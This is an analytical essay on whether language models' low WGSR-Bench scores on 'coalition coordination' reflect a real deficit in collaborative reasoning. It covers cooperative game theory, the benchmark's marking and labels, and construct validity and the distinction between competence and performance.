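# Whether Language Models' Poor Scores on Coalition Games Show a Real Deficit in Collaborative Reasoning

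## Coalition games and the games they are compared with

Researchers increasingly test large language models on games. *WGSR-Bench* (2025), a set of test questions built on a wargame, reported that models fell furthest behind elite human players on what it calls coalition coordination, and concluded that they are better suited to adversarial decisions than collaborative ones. Collaborative reasoning here means the reasoning needed to reach a joint result with others, beyond what solving the task alone requires. Whether scores like these show a real deficit in it depends first on what a coalition game is and how it differs from the games it is compared with.

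### Four kinds of game

In game theory, a game is any situation in which several players make choices and each player's result, called the payoff, also depends on the others' choices. *WGSR-Bench* groups its questions on making plans under four headings from the theory: non-cooperative, incomplete-information, sequential and cooperative games. "Coalition game" is another, less misleading name for a cooperative game.

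In a non-cooperative game, each player chooses separately and no agreement is binding. For example, the owners of two petrol stations on the same road may agree to charge a high price tomorrow, but either can still undercut the other. In a coalition game, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains, players can make binding agreements before play. Three towns deciding which of them will build a waterworks together, and how much each will pay, are in a coalition game. The distinction doesn't depend on motives, since players can be entirely selfish in a coalition game or want exactly the same thing in a non-cooperative one.

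The usual prediction for a non-cooperative game is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player would do better by changing only its own choice. Two petrol stations charging high prices are not in equilibrium if either owner would earn more by undercutting the other.

In an incomplete-information game, players do not know some facts about the others, such as their payoffs or their type. In a sealed-bid auction for a house, for example, no bidder knows what the house is worth to the others. In a sequential game, players move in turn and can respond to earlier moves, as in chess.

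These headings overlap. An open auction falls under three of the four, because bidders call out in turn, don't reveal the most they would pay and have no binding agreement with one another. Bargaining over who joins a coalition can also be sequential and involve private information. Enforceability, timing and information are separate properties of a game, and a question classified under one may be hard because of another.

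In a coordination game, players gain by fitting their choices together, and there is more than one way to do so. The standard example is the Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the boxing and the other the ballet. Both going to the boxing is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both going to the ballet. Although the players need each other, theorists class the game as non-cooperative because the players cannot make a binding agreement. A low score on "cooperative games" is therefore a different finding from a low score on games where people have to work together.

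### What each group can get

A coalition game starts with a list that gives, for every group S that could form, the total v(S) that the group can secure by working together. This list is called the characteristic function. It has seven entries for three players and 1,023 for ten.

The list does not record how a group earns its total. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, explains that the theory mostly deals with what each player will receive, taking as given that a coalition has formed and what its members can get. The standard version also assumes that outsiders cannot stop a group from reaching its total, which is a strong assumption for a wargame, where the enemy is trying to stop the group.

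The core is the set of divisions of the gains that no group of players could improve on by leaving. A division gives each player i a share x(i). It is in the core if the shares add up to the total that all the players can earn together, and if the shares of the members of every group S add up to at least v(S). If two players can earn 5 each alone and 20 together, any split of the 20 that gives both at least 5 is in the core, including 5 for one and 15 for the other. *The Core*, a set of lecture notes, uses this case to show that a stable division need not be fair.

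The Shapley value starts from contribution instead. Imagine the players entering a room one at a time, each receiving the amount by which its arrival raises what the people in the room can earn. A player's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all the orders in which the players could enter. For n players the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S) - v(S \setminus \{i\})\big]$$

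where the fraction is the share of orders in which the other members of S arrive before player i and everyone else arrives after. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this rule meets four conditions: it hands out the whole total, pays equal contributors equally, pays nothing to a player who never adds anything, and gives each player, when two games are added together, the sum of its payments in the two. Serrano treats the core as a prediction of what will hold and the Shapley value as a recommendation of what would be fair. Nothing guarantees that the two agree.

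### Three players and 100 to divide

In one example, three players, A, B and C, earn nothing alone. A and B together can earn 90, A and C 80, and B and C 70. All three together can earn 100, more than any other arrangement produces, so it seems they should be able to reach an agreement.

They can't, if settling means a division that no pair would leave. To keep each pair in, the shares have to satisfy three conditions:

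- x(A) + x(B) ≥ 90
- x(A) + x(C) ≥ 80
- x(B) + x(C) ≥ 70

When these inequalities are added together, each player's share appears twice on the left and the right-hand side comes to 240, so the total must be at least 120. Only 100 is available, so the core is empty. *The Core* gives the same pair values with a total of 120, and the core then contains exactly one division: 50 for A, 40 for B and 30 for C. With a total above 120, the core contains a range of divisions.

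A sequence of offers shows what happens at 100. Suppose A and B pair up and split their 90 into 47 and 43, leaving C with nothing. C can offer B 44 of the 70 that those two could earn and keep 26. Both gain, so B leaves A. A now has nothing and can offer C 27 of their 80, keeping 53. B is then left out and can offer A 54 of their 90. Every arrangement leaves some pair able to do better, so the offers never have to stop.

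Serrano describes another game with an empty core. In a parliament of 100 seats, one party holds 35 and five others hold 13 each, and passing a law takes 51 votes. The large party and two small ones can form a majority, and so can four small ones. However the winners divide a prize, another majority can form and give each of its members more. Serrano interprets the empty core as a sign of how fragile any agreement would be.

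The Shapley value, by contrast, always exists. For the three players, the six possible orders of arrival give these contributions:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| B, A, C | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| C, A, B | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Average | 38.3 | 33.3 | 28.3 |

The averages add up to 100, apart from rounding. Although this division is fair by Shapley's standard, every pair could get more by leaving. A and B together receive about 71.7 and could have 90, A and C receive about 66.7 and could have 80, and B and C receive about 61.7 and could have 70.

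How A, B and C will divide the 100 depends on the rules of the bargaining. Serrano describes one set of rules, from Hart and Mas-Colell, in which a player drawn at random proposes a division. If everyone accepts, the division stands. If anyone refuses, the proposer may have to leave with nothing while the others carry on. In the harshest version, a refusal always removes the proposer. When A proposes, B and C know that refusing would leave them to bargain over 70, worth 35 to each on average, so A can offer them 35 each and keep 30. B, as proposer, would offer the others 40 each and keep 20, and C would offer 45 each and keep 10. Since each player is equally likely to propose, A can expect the average of 30, 40 and 45, which is 38.3. The same calculation gives 33.3 for B and 28.3 for C, and these averages are exactly the players' Shapley values. Other procedures, in which anyone may speak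 at any moment and a coalition leaves as soon as its members agree, lead to the core when there is one.

Some questions about a coalition game, such as "Is the core empty?" and "What is B's Shapley value?", have one right answer. Others, such as "Which coalition should form, and on what terms?", may have none, or several that are equally defensible. The encyclopedia article *Game Theory and Strategic Interaction* notes that the many solution concepts differ in both their assumptions and their predictions. If a marker bases the reference answer on one concept, a player who reasoned well from another loses points. The same problem can arise in other games, such as the Battle of the Sexes, which has more than one equilibrium. Evaluators therefore need to check the marking scheme before they blame the player for a low mark on an open question about coalitions.

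### When players care about the company

In some coalition games, players do not bargain over money. *Hedonic Coalitions* (Greenberg and Dreze, 1980) studies people who care about which group they belong to as well as what they consume. Later work often leaves out consumption. *Hedonic games* (Aziz and Savani, 2016) defines a hedonic game as one in which each player cares only about who is in its own group, and not about how the other players are grouped. The outcome is a grouping of the players, with nothing to divide among them.

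A grouping is Nash-stable if no single player would gain by leaving for another group or to be alone. Some games have no Nash-stable grouping, including the running example that Aziz and Savani use, in which three players all like pairs best and would rather be alone than in a group of three. Player 1 prefers 2 to 3, player 2 prefers 3 to 1, and player 3 prefers 1 to 2. If 1 and 2 are paired, 2 leaves to join 3. If 2 and 3 are paired, 3 leaves to join 1, and if 1 and 3 are paired, 1 leaves to join 2. If all three are together, each would rather be alone, and if all three are alone, each would rather be in a pair.

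The earlier game with contractors A, B and C becomes hedonic if the law requires every group to split its earnings equally. A and B would then get 45 each as a pair, A and C 40 each, B and C 35 each, and all three together 33.3 each. The group of three is Nash-stable because anyone who leaves to work alone earns nothing. But A and B would both earn more by leaving as a pair. No group could then do better by leaving, so the new grouping is core-stable. It isn't Nash-stable, because C would gain by joining A and B, and Nash stability doesn't require their consent. No other grouping passes either test, so a player who answers "all three" and a player who answers "A and B" may both have reasoned perfectly, each using a different test.

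### Four things that go by the name of working together

Much of the confusion about models and collaboration comes from conflating four activities that can succeed or fail separately: cooperating, coordinating, forming a coalition, and carrying out a shared plan. Escape Room, a small game from *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025), is enough to distinguish them. Two players each choose a lever or a door. If one pulls the lever while the other takes the door, the player at the door gains 10 and the player at the lever loses 1. If both make the same choice, each loses 1.

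Cooperating means choosing the group's good over one's own, which in Escape Room takes willingness but not much calculation. A selfish player does at least as well at the door as at the lever, whatever the other player does, so two selfish players both go to the door and each lose 1. A player who pulls the lever gives up the chance of 10 so that the pair can get a total of 9.

Coordinating means making choices that fit together, which here means taking different roles. Two generous players who both rush to the lever have cooperated fully, but they still lose 1 each because they had no way to tell who would do what.

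Forming a coalition means choosing partners and agreeing on terms. Two players have only the terms to settle. Hua and colleagues calculate that the player at the door should pay the other 5.5, which leaves both with 4.5, their Shapley value. If the deal is certain to hold, both roles are worth the same to each player, and the game becomes a plain coordination game. If a third player could work the lever for less, the players would have to consider rivals and walkouts, as A, B and C did.

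The players then have to carry out the plan, which means pulling the lever at the right moment, holding it, and noticing if the other player has gone to the wrong door. This step takes no effort in a payoff table, but it is the bulk of the work in most real tasks. The characteristic function leaves it out, since giving A and B a value of 90 already assumes that they can do the job together. A general who coordinates the tanks and infantry of a single army is carrying out a plan, and may be solving a hard coordination problem, but is not forming a coalition, because the tanks have no interests of their own and no other group to join.

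A player can therefore do badly in a joint task while having most of the skills it requires. For example, a player may refuse the lever despite understanding the game perfectly, or negotiate excellent terms and then lose track of the plan on the third move.

### How a language model plays

A language model cannot make moves in a game directly and, by default, has no memory of earlier rounds. A program describes the situation in a text prompt, sends it to the model, and reads a move from the reply. For small games in which two players choose at the same time, the usual method is to convert the payoff table into ordinary language, according to *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025). A prompt for Escape Room would state the two options and the four possible results, and ask for a one-word reply.

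Longer games repeat the exchange. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran hedonic games in which six agents, each a language model, had to sort themselves into groups to answer a quiz question. Each round, every agent received the question and the current grouping, and replied whether it would rather stay or move. One agent then moved, and the program updated the grouping. The game ended when no agent wanted to move or after 30 rounds. Such an experiment measures a model together with its prompt, and the prompts here came in several versions. The plainest asked only for a preference, while the most elaborate told the model to first go through the members' skills, the gaps and overlaps, the likely result and the drawbacks of a larger group.

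When players may talk, the program copies one model's words into the next one's prompt. Hua and colleagues prescribe a format in which a model announces its intended action, proposes a payment and gives a reason, or accepts, rejects or counters another player's proposal. Whether a promise is binding depends on the program. If the program transfers the 5.5 automatically once both sides agree, the players have something close to a coalition game. If the player who took the door can still choose whether to pay, the same conversation is part of a non-cooperative game, and a sensible player at the lever should trust the promise less.

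In some tests, the model doesn't play a game. Researchers describe a position, ask what the player should do, and mark the written answer. *WGSR-Bench* does this with multiple-choice questions and free-form plans. When such a question involves allies, the model faces no actual ally who could object, ask for more or break a promise.

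## The WGSR-Bench result on coalition coordination

Qiyue Yin, Kaiqi Huang and colleagues at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences published *WGSR-Bench* in June 2025. The finding about coalitions comes from one column of one results table, which covers four language models and three groups of people. How much that column shows about collaboration depends on the questions and how the team marked the answers.

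### From recorded battles to questions

The wargame is a computer game in which a red side and a blue side fight on a map of hexagons. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2023) explain in *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame* why it is hard for machines. Neither side sees everything the other does, and a game can take thousands of decisions. Dice affect the result of every attack, and a destroyed unit never comes back. The sides are also unequal. In some missions red has the weaker force but better reconnaissance, while blue has more tanks.

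The game runs on an online platform called MiaoSuan. Its archive holds more than 400,000 games from 225 scenarios, played by tens of thousands of people and over 1,000 AI agents. Some scenarios have three units a side, and others have over a hundred on one side alone.

The team made 1,208 questions from this archive. The first part of the benchmark has 424 questions that test whether a model can tell from the map where each unit is, which side is stronger, and how the battle is going. Another 420 questions are about the opponent. The model either infers from an enemy's moves how much risk the enemy likes to take and how long it will wait for a reward, or is given that information in the prompt and predicts the next move. The remaining 364, which include the coalition questions, ask for decisions and plans.

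### Maps, plans and a machine marker

A planning question includes a picture of the map with its units and terrain, and text about the forces, the latest moves and the conditions. The model picks an answer or writes a plan.

WGSR-Bench introduces one of its four types of planning question as "cooperative games" but calls it "coalition coordination" in the results table, without explaining the change. The overview lists 29 subtasks, while the chapter on planning lists 28. The overview names two of them, deceptive tactical decisions and anticipatory decisions, and neither name suggests that an ally is involved. The paper doesn't say how many coalition questions there are, or how many of them are multiple-choice.

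Another language model, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, marks the answers. It grades each one from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

- whether the facts about the position are right
- whether the reasoning is consistent
- whether the answer follows sound principles of play
- how well it predicts what will happen
- how clear and complete it is

An original idea can earn one extra point. The marker also compares the answer with a reference answer, although the team accepts that a different plan may be just as good. The final score is a weighted total from 0 to 100.

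A score of 61.2 is therefore closer to an essay grade than to the percentage of questions a model got right. The weights also change with the type of task, so a 60 on coalition questions may reflect different qualities from a 60 on non-cooperative ones. None of the qualities is specific to working with others. A plan that puts a tank in the wrong place loses marks whether it is for a joint attack or an ambush by a single unit. In the team's own breakdown, GPT-4.1 is notably weak at factual correctness and predicting consequences, and both weaknesses would lose it marks in any category.

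One of the four models tested, Qwen 2.5 VL, belongs to the same family as the model that did the marking. It came third, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but the team doesn't report how often human markers agreed with the marking model.

The benchmark as a whole compares models with about 150 people from professional colleges and universities, divided into three groups by skill. The lowest group had basic knowledge of game theory and little practical experience, and the middle group were experienced players. The elite group included national-level competitive players and military strategy instructors, so it sets a very high standard.

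For the planning part, people watched a slide presentation of each scenario, played several rounds in which they saw the consequences of their decisions, and then wrote an analysis. WGSR-Bench says that people and models received identical scenarios, but it describes no such rounds for the models. If the models answered without seeing how earlier decisions turned out, feedback may explain some of the human lead.

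### The scores

These are the scores on the planning questions, in the order of the overall ranking:

| Participant | Overall | Non-cooperative | Incomplete information | Sequential | Coalition coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite humans | 92.3 | 91.5 | 93.8 | 92.1 | 94.2 |
| Expert humans | 80.7 | 79.2 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.0 | 58.2 | 63.1 | 59.4 | 61.2 |
| Claude 3.7 | 56.9 | 61.5 | 60.5 | 58.5 | 50.6 |
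| Qwen 2.5 VL | 51.1 | 58.8 | 55.6 | 48.3 | 51.4 |
| Average humans | 45.0 | 42.8 | 46.5 | 44.7 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 30.0 | 24.6 | 32.0 | 35.7 | 33.1 |

GPT-4.1, the best model on coalition coordination, scored 61.2, which is 33.0 points below the elite players' 94.2. But the best model in each of the other categories is also far behind the elite players, by 30.0 points on non-cooperative games, 30.7 on incomplete-information games and 32.7 on sequential games. Anything special about coalition questions therefore accounts for at most 3 points of the gap, and for only 0.3 if the comparison is with sequential games.

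The best model is also not the same one throughout. Claude 3.7 leads on non-cooperative games and GPT-4.1 on the rest. Here is how far each model trails the elite players:

| Model | Non-cooperative | Incomplete information | Sequential | Coalition coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.3 | 30.7 | 32.7 | 33.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 33.6 | 43.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 32.7 | 38.2 | 43.8 | 42.8 |
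| Gemini 2.5 | 66.9 | 61.8 | 56.4 | 61.1 |

Claude 3.7 is the only model whose widest gap is on coalition coordination. GPT-4.1, which supplies the headline figure, has a slightly wider gap on non-cooperative games than on coalition coordination, and non-cooperative games also give it its lowest score. Qwen 2.5 VL has its widest gap on sequential games, and Gemini 2.5 has its widest on non-cooperative games.

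Averaged over the four models, the coalition gap is still the widest, at 45.1 points compared with 40.7 to 41.6 for the other categories. But most of that difference comes from Claude's 50.6. Without Claude, the average gap is 45.6 points for coalition and between 43.6 and 44.3 for the other three categories.

The choice of human group also matters, because coalition coordination is the elite players' best category. Against the expert group, GPT-4.1's gap in coalition coordination is 17.2 points, the smallest of its four gaps.

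The reported overall scores cannot be averages of the four category scores weighted by the number of questions in each, so a reader cannot use them to work out the number of coalition questions. The scores of Qwen 2.5 VL and Gemini 2.5 add up to 83.4, 87.6, 84.0 and 84.5 in the four categories. If the same weights applied to both models, their overall scores would add up to at least 83.4, but they add up to 81.1. Either the overall score includes something besides the categories or one of the figures is wrong.

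### Allies or units?

"Coalition" suggests players who have their own interests and decide whom to join. The *WGSR-Bench* paper includes no sample coalition question, so readers have to infer what these questions contain from the rest of the paper and the team's other work.

Two remarks in the paper support the ordinary meaning. The team says the planning questions extend to "complex coalition formation under uncertainty", and that models struggle most when several agents' goals partly agree and partly conflict. A question about an allied commander who wants to win but prefers not to lose any tanks would fit both remarks.

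Stronger evidence suggests that "coalition coordination" means coordination among units on the same side. All the questions come from recorded games on MiaoSuan, and wargames of this kind have only two sides, red and blue, so there is no third party to win over. *AI in Human-computer Gaming (2021)*, an earlier paper from the team, describes a wargame as a fight between two players who each control a collection of combat units, and still lists "multi-agent cooperation" among its difficulties.

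Yin and colleagues explain that the two sides in such a game are in pure competition, but the units on the same side have to work together, and a researcher can treat them as a team that maximises a shared payoff. One difficulty is that actions take different amounts of time, so one unit may still be busy when another needs a new order. Their survey also includes the Shapley value as a way of dividing credit among the members of a team when training a program, though those members could not threaten to leave the team.

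The institute had rated an AI on this skill before. Players and experts graded AlphaWar, one of its earlier wargame programs, on five abilities, including how well it used its forces together. Chen's *Chinese AI plays war games like a human* reported that AlphaWar trailed top human strategists in unit coordination and in the use of weapons. AlphaWar learned partly by playing against itself and is not a language model. Its weakness suggests that the best human wargamers are especially good at getting units to work together, and that a machine can fall short of them for reasons unrelated to how language models collaborate.

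A coalition question is most likely about how one commander should use several units together. In an invented example, infantry hold a hill with two tanks waiting behind it, and the model has to decide which tank moves first and which unit covers it. The model would have a real coordination problem to solve, but no coalition to form.

The theoretical labels do little to settle the matter. The team says the planning questions are grounded in combinatorial game theory, which normally deals with two-player games like Nim, where players take turns, see everything and face no element of chance. That theory has neither coalitions nor hidden information. The headings seem to sort wargame decisions loosely, and some coalition questions may involve more independent allies than the invented example does. Even in those questions, the model would have no actual partner whose reply it could misread.

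### From the gap to its cause

The team concludes that models are better suited to "adversarial single-agent decision-making" than to tasks in which several agents have to work together, because they did relatively better on non-cooperative and incomplete-information games. It calls the 33-point gap "directly attributable to insufficient multi-agent reasoning capabilities" and attributes this weakness to the transformer, the design behind current language models, which it says loses track of several agents' goals over long periods.

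The contrast between single-agent and multi-agent decisions doesn't match the test. In every category, one model working alone answers questions about a fight between two sides. If coalition questions are about the units of one side, they are as adversarial as the rest, since the tanks coordinate to beat the enemy. Non-cooperative questions from the same archive may also involve many units.

Models' scores on the questions about the opponent also count against the idea that they are suited to adversarial decisions. Predicting what an enemy will do is highly adversarial, yet the best of the three models on that part, DeepSeek R1, scored 49.1, compared with 85.5 for elite players and 77.9 for people with no professional training. When the prompt described the enemy as a risk-taker, the best model scored 35.2 at predicting its next move, and elite players scored 83.0. Different models answered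 the planning questions, so the sizes of the gaps on the two sets of questions aren't directly comparable.

Plan length could explain part of the coalition result. The team reports that models are 60–70% accurate on plans of 50 to 100 steps, but only 35–40% accurate on complete campaigns of more than 150 steps. It describes the coalition deficit as trouble with "extended strategic sequences involving multiple interacting agents", which doesn't separate the length of a plan from the number of agents in it. If coalition questions tend to need longer plans, length alone could lower the scores. The team doesn't report a comparison between coalition questions and other questions that need equally long plans, which would be a fair test.

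The models may also score poorly on coordination because they misread the map. In the first part of the benchmark, people scored 85.9 on analysing complex situations and the best model scored 37.5, a gap of 48.4 points. That part again tested different models, but the planning questions use pictures of the same kind of map. To plan for five units, a model has to know where all five are, but it may still make the right decision about one unit if it misreads the positions of the other four. Giving the models the same questions with the positions described in words would show how much of the gap comes from the pictures. The team doesn't report having tried this.

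The team identifies changing plans in the middle of a game, rather than coalition coordination, as the largest weakness. It says the best models reach only 45% of expert performance at changing plans, while GPT-4.1 reaches 78% on coalition coordination.

The scores give even less support to the explanation based on the transformer's design. To test it, researchers would need to change the design and see whether the coalition gap shrinks while the other gaps stay the same. The team mentions early experiments in which giving each agent its own attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pick out relevant information, brought improvements of 15–20% in simplified scenarios. It doesn't describe the scenarios or give a comparison with single-agent tasks.

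The team also doesn't say how many people in each group answered the coalition questions, how much their scores varied, or how many times each model answered, so we can't rule out that a difference of 3 points between categories is chance.

### A model in command of one side

The paper also describes an agent that plays the wargame. A language model from the Chinese company Zhipu sets the strategy, and rule-based functions turn it into a plan. The team had not yet connected the agent to the modules for reading the map and judging the opponent.

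The agent played 16 scenarios against a demonstration program, which sometimes played red and sometimes blue. Averaged over the scenarios, the agent won about 41% of its games, 19% against red and 63% against blue. In one scenario it lost every game against red and won every game against blue. In a game with unequal sides, such differences may be due as much to the scenario as to the model.

The team takes these results as a sign that language models are at an early stage in strategic reasoning. If anything, the results are evidence of weakness in an adversarial task. They add no evidence about collaboration, because the agent had an enemy but no partner.

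An overlapping team produced a stronger agent at about the same time. In *Decision Technology Based on Large Language Model for Wargame*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had a language model assign tasks to small teams of units and then to the individual units. The agent had a memory and could learn from lost games. It won 81.0% of its games against three other programs, including AlphaWar.

When the researchers removed the component that let allied teams coordinate, the figure fell to 74.4%. Removing the memory instead lowered it only to 78.0%. In a recorded game without the coordination component, one team had a single vehicle left to capture an objective, and two nearby teams did not help. With the component in place, a neighbouring team came to support a lone tank.

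So how well a language model coordinates its units depends partly on the program around it. A model that answers one question about a position, with no messages between teams and no chance to revise, may do worse than it would in a better system. But Wang and colleagues did not test partners with separate interests, so their result doesn't measure coalition formation, and the *WGSR-Bench* questions probably don't either.

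### Newer models

The four models that answered the planning questions date from the first half of 2025. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 146 on it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which dates from February 2026 and is no longer recent either, scores 155. *WGSR-Bench* predicted that models could match its expert group within two or three development cycles.

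Nobody appears to have published a rerun that would test the prediction. *WARBENCH (2026)*, another benchmark of military decisions, cites *WGSR-Bench* as an example of a test built on wargame replays and criticises it for leaving out the laws of war and the limits of military hardware. That discussion doesn't address the coalition result.

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) generated new betting games in which two players hide information from each other and one player's gain is the other's loss. On 27 games with a known solution, frontier models did as well as equilibrium play guarantees, while weaker models lost to equilibrium play. Newer models may therefore have closed much of the gap on incomplete-information games, one of the categories that *WGSR-Bench* used for comparison. It is unknown whether they have also caught up on its coalition questions, so the difference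 between the two categories could now be wider than in 2025, or gone.

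## What a real deficit in collaborative reasoning would mean

A low score on coalition questions is a fact about a model's answers. A deficit in collaborative reasoning is a claim about what the model can do. *WGSR-Bench* gets from one to the other in a few sentences, but the full argument needs four premises:

1. Models score lower on coalition tasks than on other tasks.
2. The scores are comparable across types of game.
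3. Coalition tasks require collaborative reasoning, and the other tasks require less of it or none.
4. Nothing else that differs between the tasks explains the gap.

Therefore, models lack collaborative reasoning.

Even if all four premises hold, "lack" is too strong, because a model that scores 61 where elite players score 94 has some of whatever ability the questions test. At most, the premises would show that models are worse at collaborative reasoning than at the reasoning the other tasks require.

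### What would support each premise

Scores alone can establish Premise 1, but it is less secure than it looks, because GPT-4.1, the best model, did better on coalition questions than on non-cooperative ones, and Claude 3.7 accounts for most of the low average across the four models. To support the premise, researchers need more models, several runs of each, and an estimate of how much the scores vary by chance. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

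Premise 2 requires a common scale for scores on different types of question. If coalition questions are harder for everyone, or the marker is stricter on them, a model can score lower on them without being any worse at the skill they test. *WGSR-Bench* compares models with elite players, which risks the bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls anthropofabulation, or scoring nonhumans against an inflated picture of human competence. But three of the four models outscored the average group on coalition questions. Comparing the models with people of every skill level who had the same preparation would give better evidence.

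Premise 3 is about what the questions contain. A reader could check whether a good answer to them depends on what another decision-maker knows, wants or will do. Predicting an enemy also depends on those things, so the other decision-maker must also be someone with whom the player needs to reach a result.

Premise 4 requires experiments that change one thing at a time. Any other difference between the tasks that could produce the gap by itself is a confound, and plan length may be one. Bean and colleagues recommend separately testing the additional skills that a task requires. If coalition questions require a model to read a map, researchers can test map reading first and avoid counting a misread map as a failure to collaborate.

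### Construct validity

Premise 3 raises a special case of a problem that psychologists have long had with tests of things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named after. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate this with a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If the examiners test him only on vases from the Yuan dynasty, his score is evidence about Ming vases only as far as the two kinds are alike. Similarly, scores on a test about the units of a single army would be evidence about coalition formation only as far as the two tasks are alike.

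Researchers can check construct validity in several ways. A test has content validity if its questions cover all the important parts of the ability, which for coalitions would include choosing partners, agreeing on terms and carrying out a plan. It has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same ability, so models that do badly on coalition questions should also do badly when they negotiate with other agents. It has discriminant validity if its results don't simply follow those of tests of something else, such as general skill at wargames. Four models are too few to check convergent or discriminant validity. Ecological validity depends on how closely the test resembles the conditions in which people will use the model.

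Loose labels make the problem worse. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, write that agents with aligned payoffs are essentially playing a cooperative game, and that coordination corresponds to "equilibrium selection or coalition formation". Neither statement fits the standard distinction between cooperative and non-cooperative games. A benchmark team that follows this looser usage could in good faith file a question about two tanks under "cooperative games", and readers would then take the score as evidence about alliances. That mistake is likely because, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out, researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities.

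### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion. For example, a student can fail an exam out of nerves despite knowing the subject, or pass by cheating without knowing it. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics in the 1960s.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should distinguish performance from competence when machines fail, as psychologists already do with infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But at a puppet show, they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They seem to know about gravity, and may drop things because they can't yet control their hands.

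The same approach can confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers never speak English, but that may be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract, this was much stronger evidence of a missing ability.

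Firestone suggests making comparisons fair by putting human limits on machines, putting machine limits on people, or adapting the task to each. Researchers could apply this to the wargame questions by having elite players answer them without practice rounds, which *WGSR-Bench* describes for people but not for models.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. This lets them apply the distinction to language models without assuming that models know things as people do. They criticise treating every failure as evidence that a model lacks competence. A competent model may fail because the task makes an irrelevant demand, because it has too little computation before it must answer, or because another process inside the network interferes. In one of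 their examples, people had done better than language models on deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

Not everyone accepts that the distinction applies to language models. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) sees no reason to think that more time or working memory would change how current models handle nested sentences, whereas limited memory is the usual explanation for why people struggle with them. That may hold for grammar, but it is a weak objection when applied to reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf point to models that fail a problem and then solve it when they can write out more steps.

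*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating the probabilities a model assigns to sentences as its competence, and its replies to prompts as its performance. This distinction works better for grammar than for collaboration, because no single sentence's probability would show whether a model can negotiate.

### A definition of the deficit

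Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Their proposal can be adapted to collaboration. A model has a deficit in collaborative reasoning, for a given kind of joint task, if it does not reliably do its part in reaching the joint result even though:

- it can solve the task when it has all the information and control itself
- the rules and its partners leave the result within reach
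- it is trying to reach that result, with clear instructions and enough time to reason.

"Reliably" matters because a model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) therefore gives a model four attempts at each task. If a model solved nine out of ten tasks at least once, but none on all four attempts, it would have a ceiling of 90 and a floor of 0. That model would be able to do the work but not dependably, while a model with a low ceiling fails most tasks on every attempt.

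The game with A, B and C shows what the definition leaves out. Suppose C is a language model, and A and B have paired up without it. C could still win B over by offering 44 of the 70 that B and C can earn, but it makes no such offer and ends with nothing. There are at least four possible reasons:

- C can't work out what B would accept, even with plenty of time and a clear goal. The ability is missing, and this is the only one of the four that counts as a deficit.
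- C makes the offer as soon as the prompt suggests thinking about what each rival would accept. The ability was there, but the original prompt did not elicit it.
- C sees the offer but prefers not to break up other players' agreements. This is a disposition.
- C thinks that 70 minus 44 is 16 and decides that the deal isn't worth making. This is an ordinary reasoning error that happens to occur in a group task.

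All four would produce the same score. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues generally for measuring dispositions, which it calls propensities, alongside capabilities, and reports that using both improves predictions of performance.

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, add a possibility that is harder to place, in which the network contains the relevant information but does not use it in choosing an action. From the outside, this can look just like an ability that the prompt failed to elicit. To tell them apart, researchers would have to alter the information inside the network and see whether the model's choices change. Van Duijn and colleagues found almost no such evidence for language models that act as agents.

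Missing and unelicited abilities can also be hard to tell apart, because a prompt may do some of the reasoning itself. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured what pairs of agents lose by working together:

$$\text{loss} = s_{\text{solo}} - s_{\text{pair}}$$

In this study, the solo score comes from one model that sees the whole problem, and the pair score comes from two copies that each see part of it and can exchange messages. A single model given both partial views did almost as well as it did with the whole problem, so difficulty in combining the views isn't the main cause of the pair's lower score. This result bears on premise 4. The paper concludes that the loss isn't a reasoning deficit, partly because a better prompt recovered some of it.

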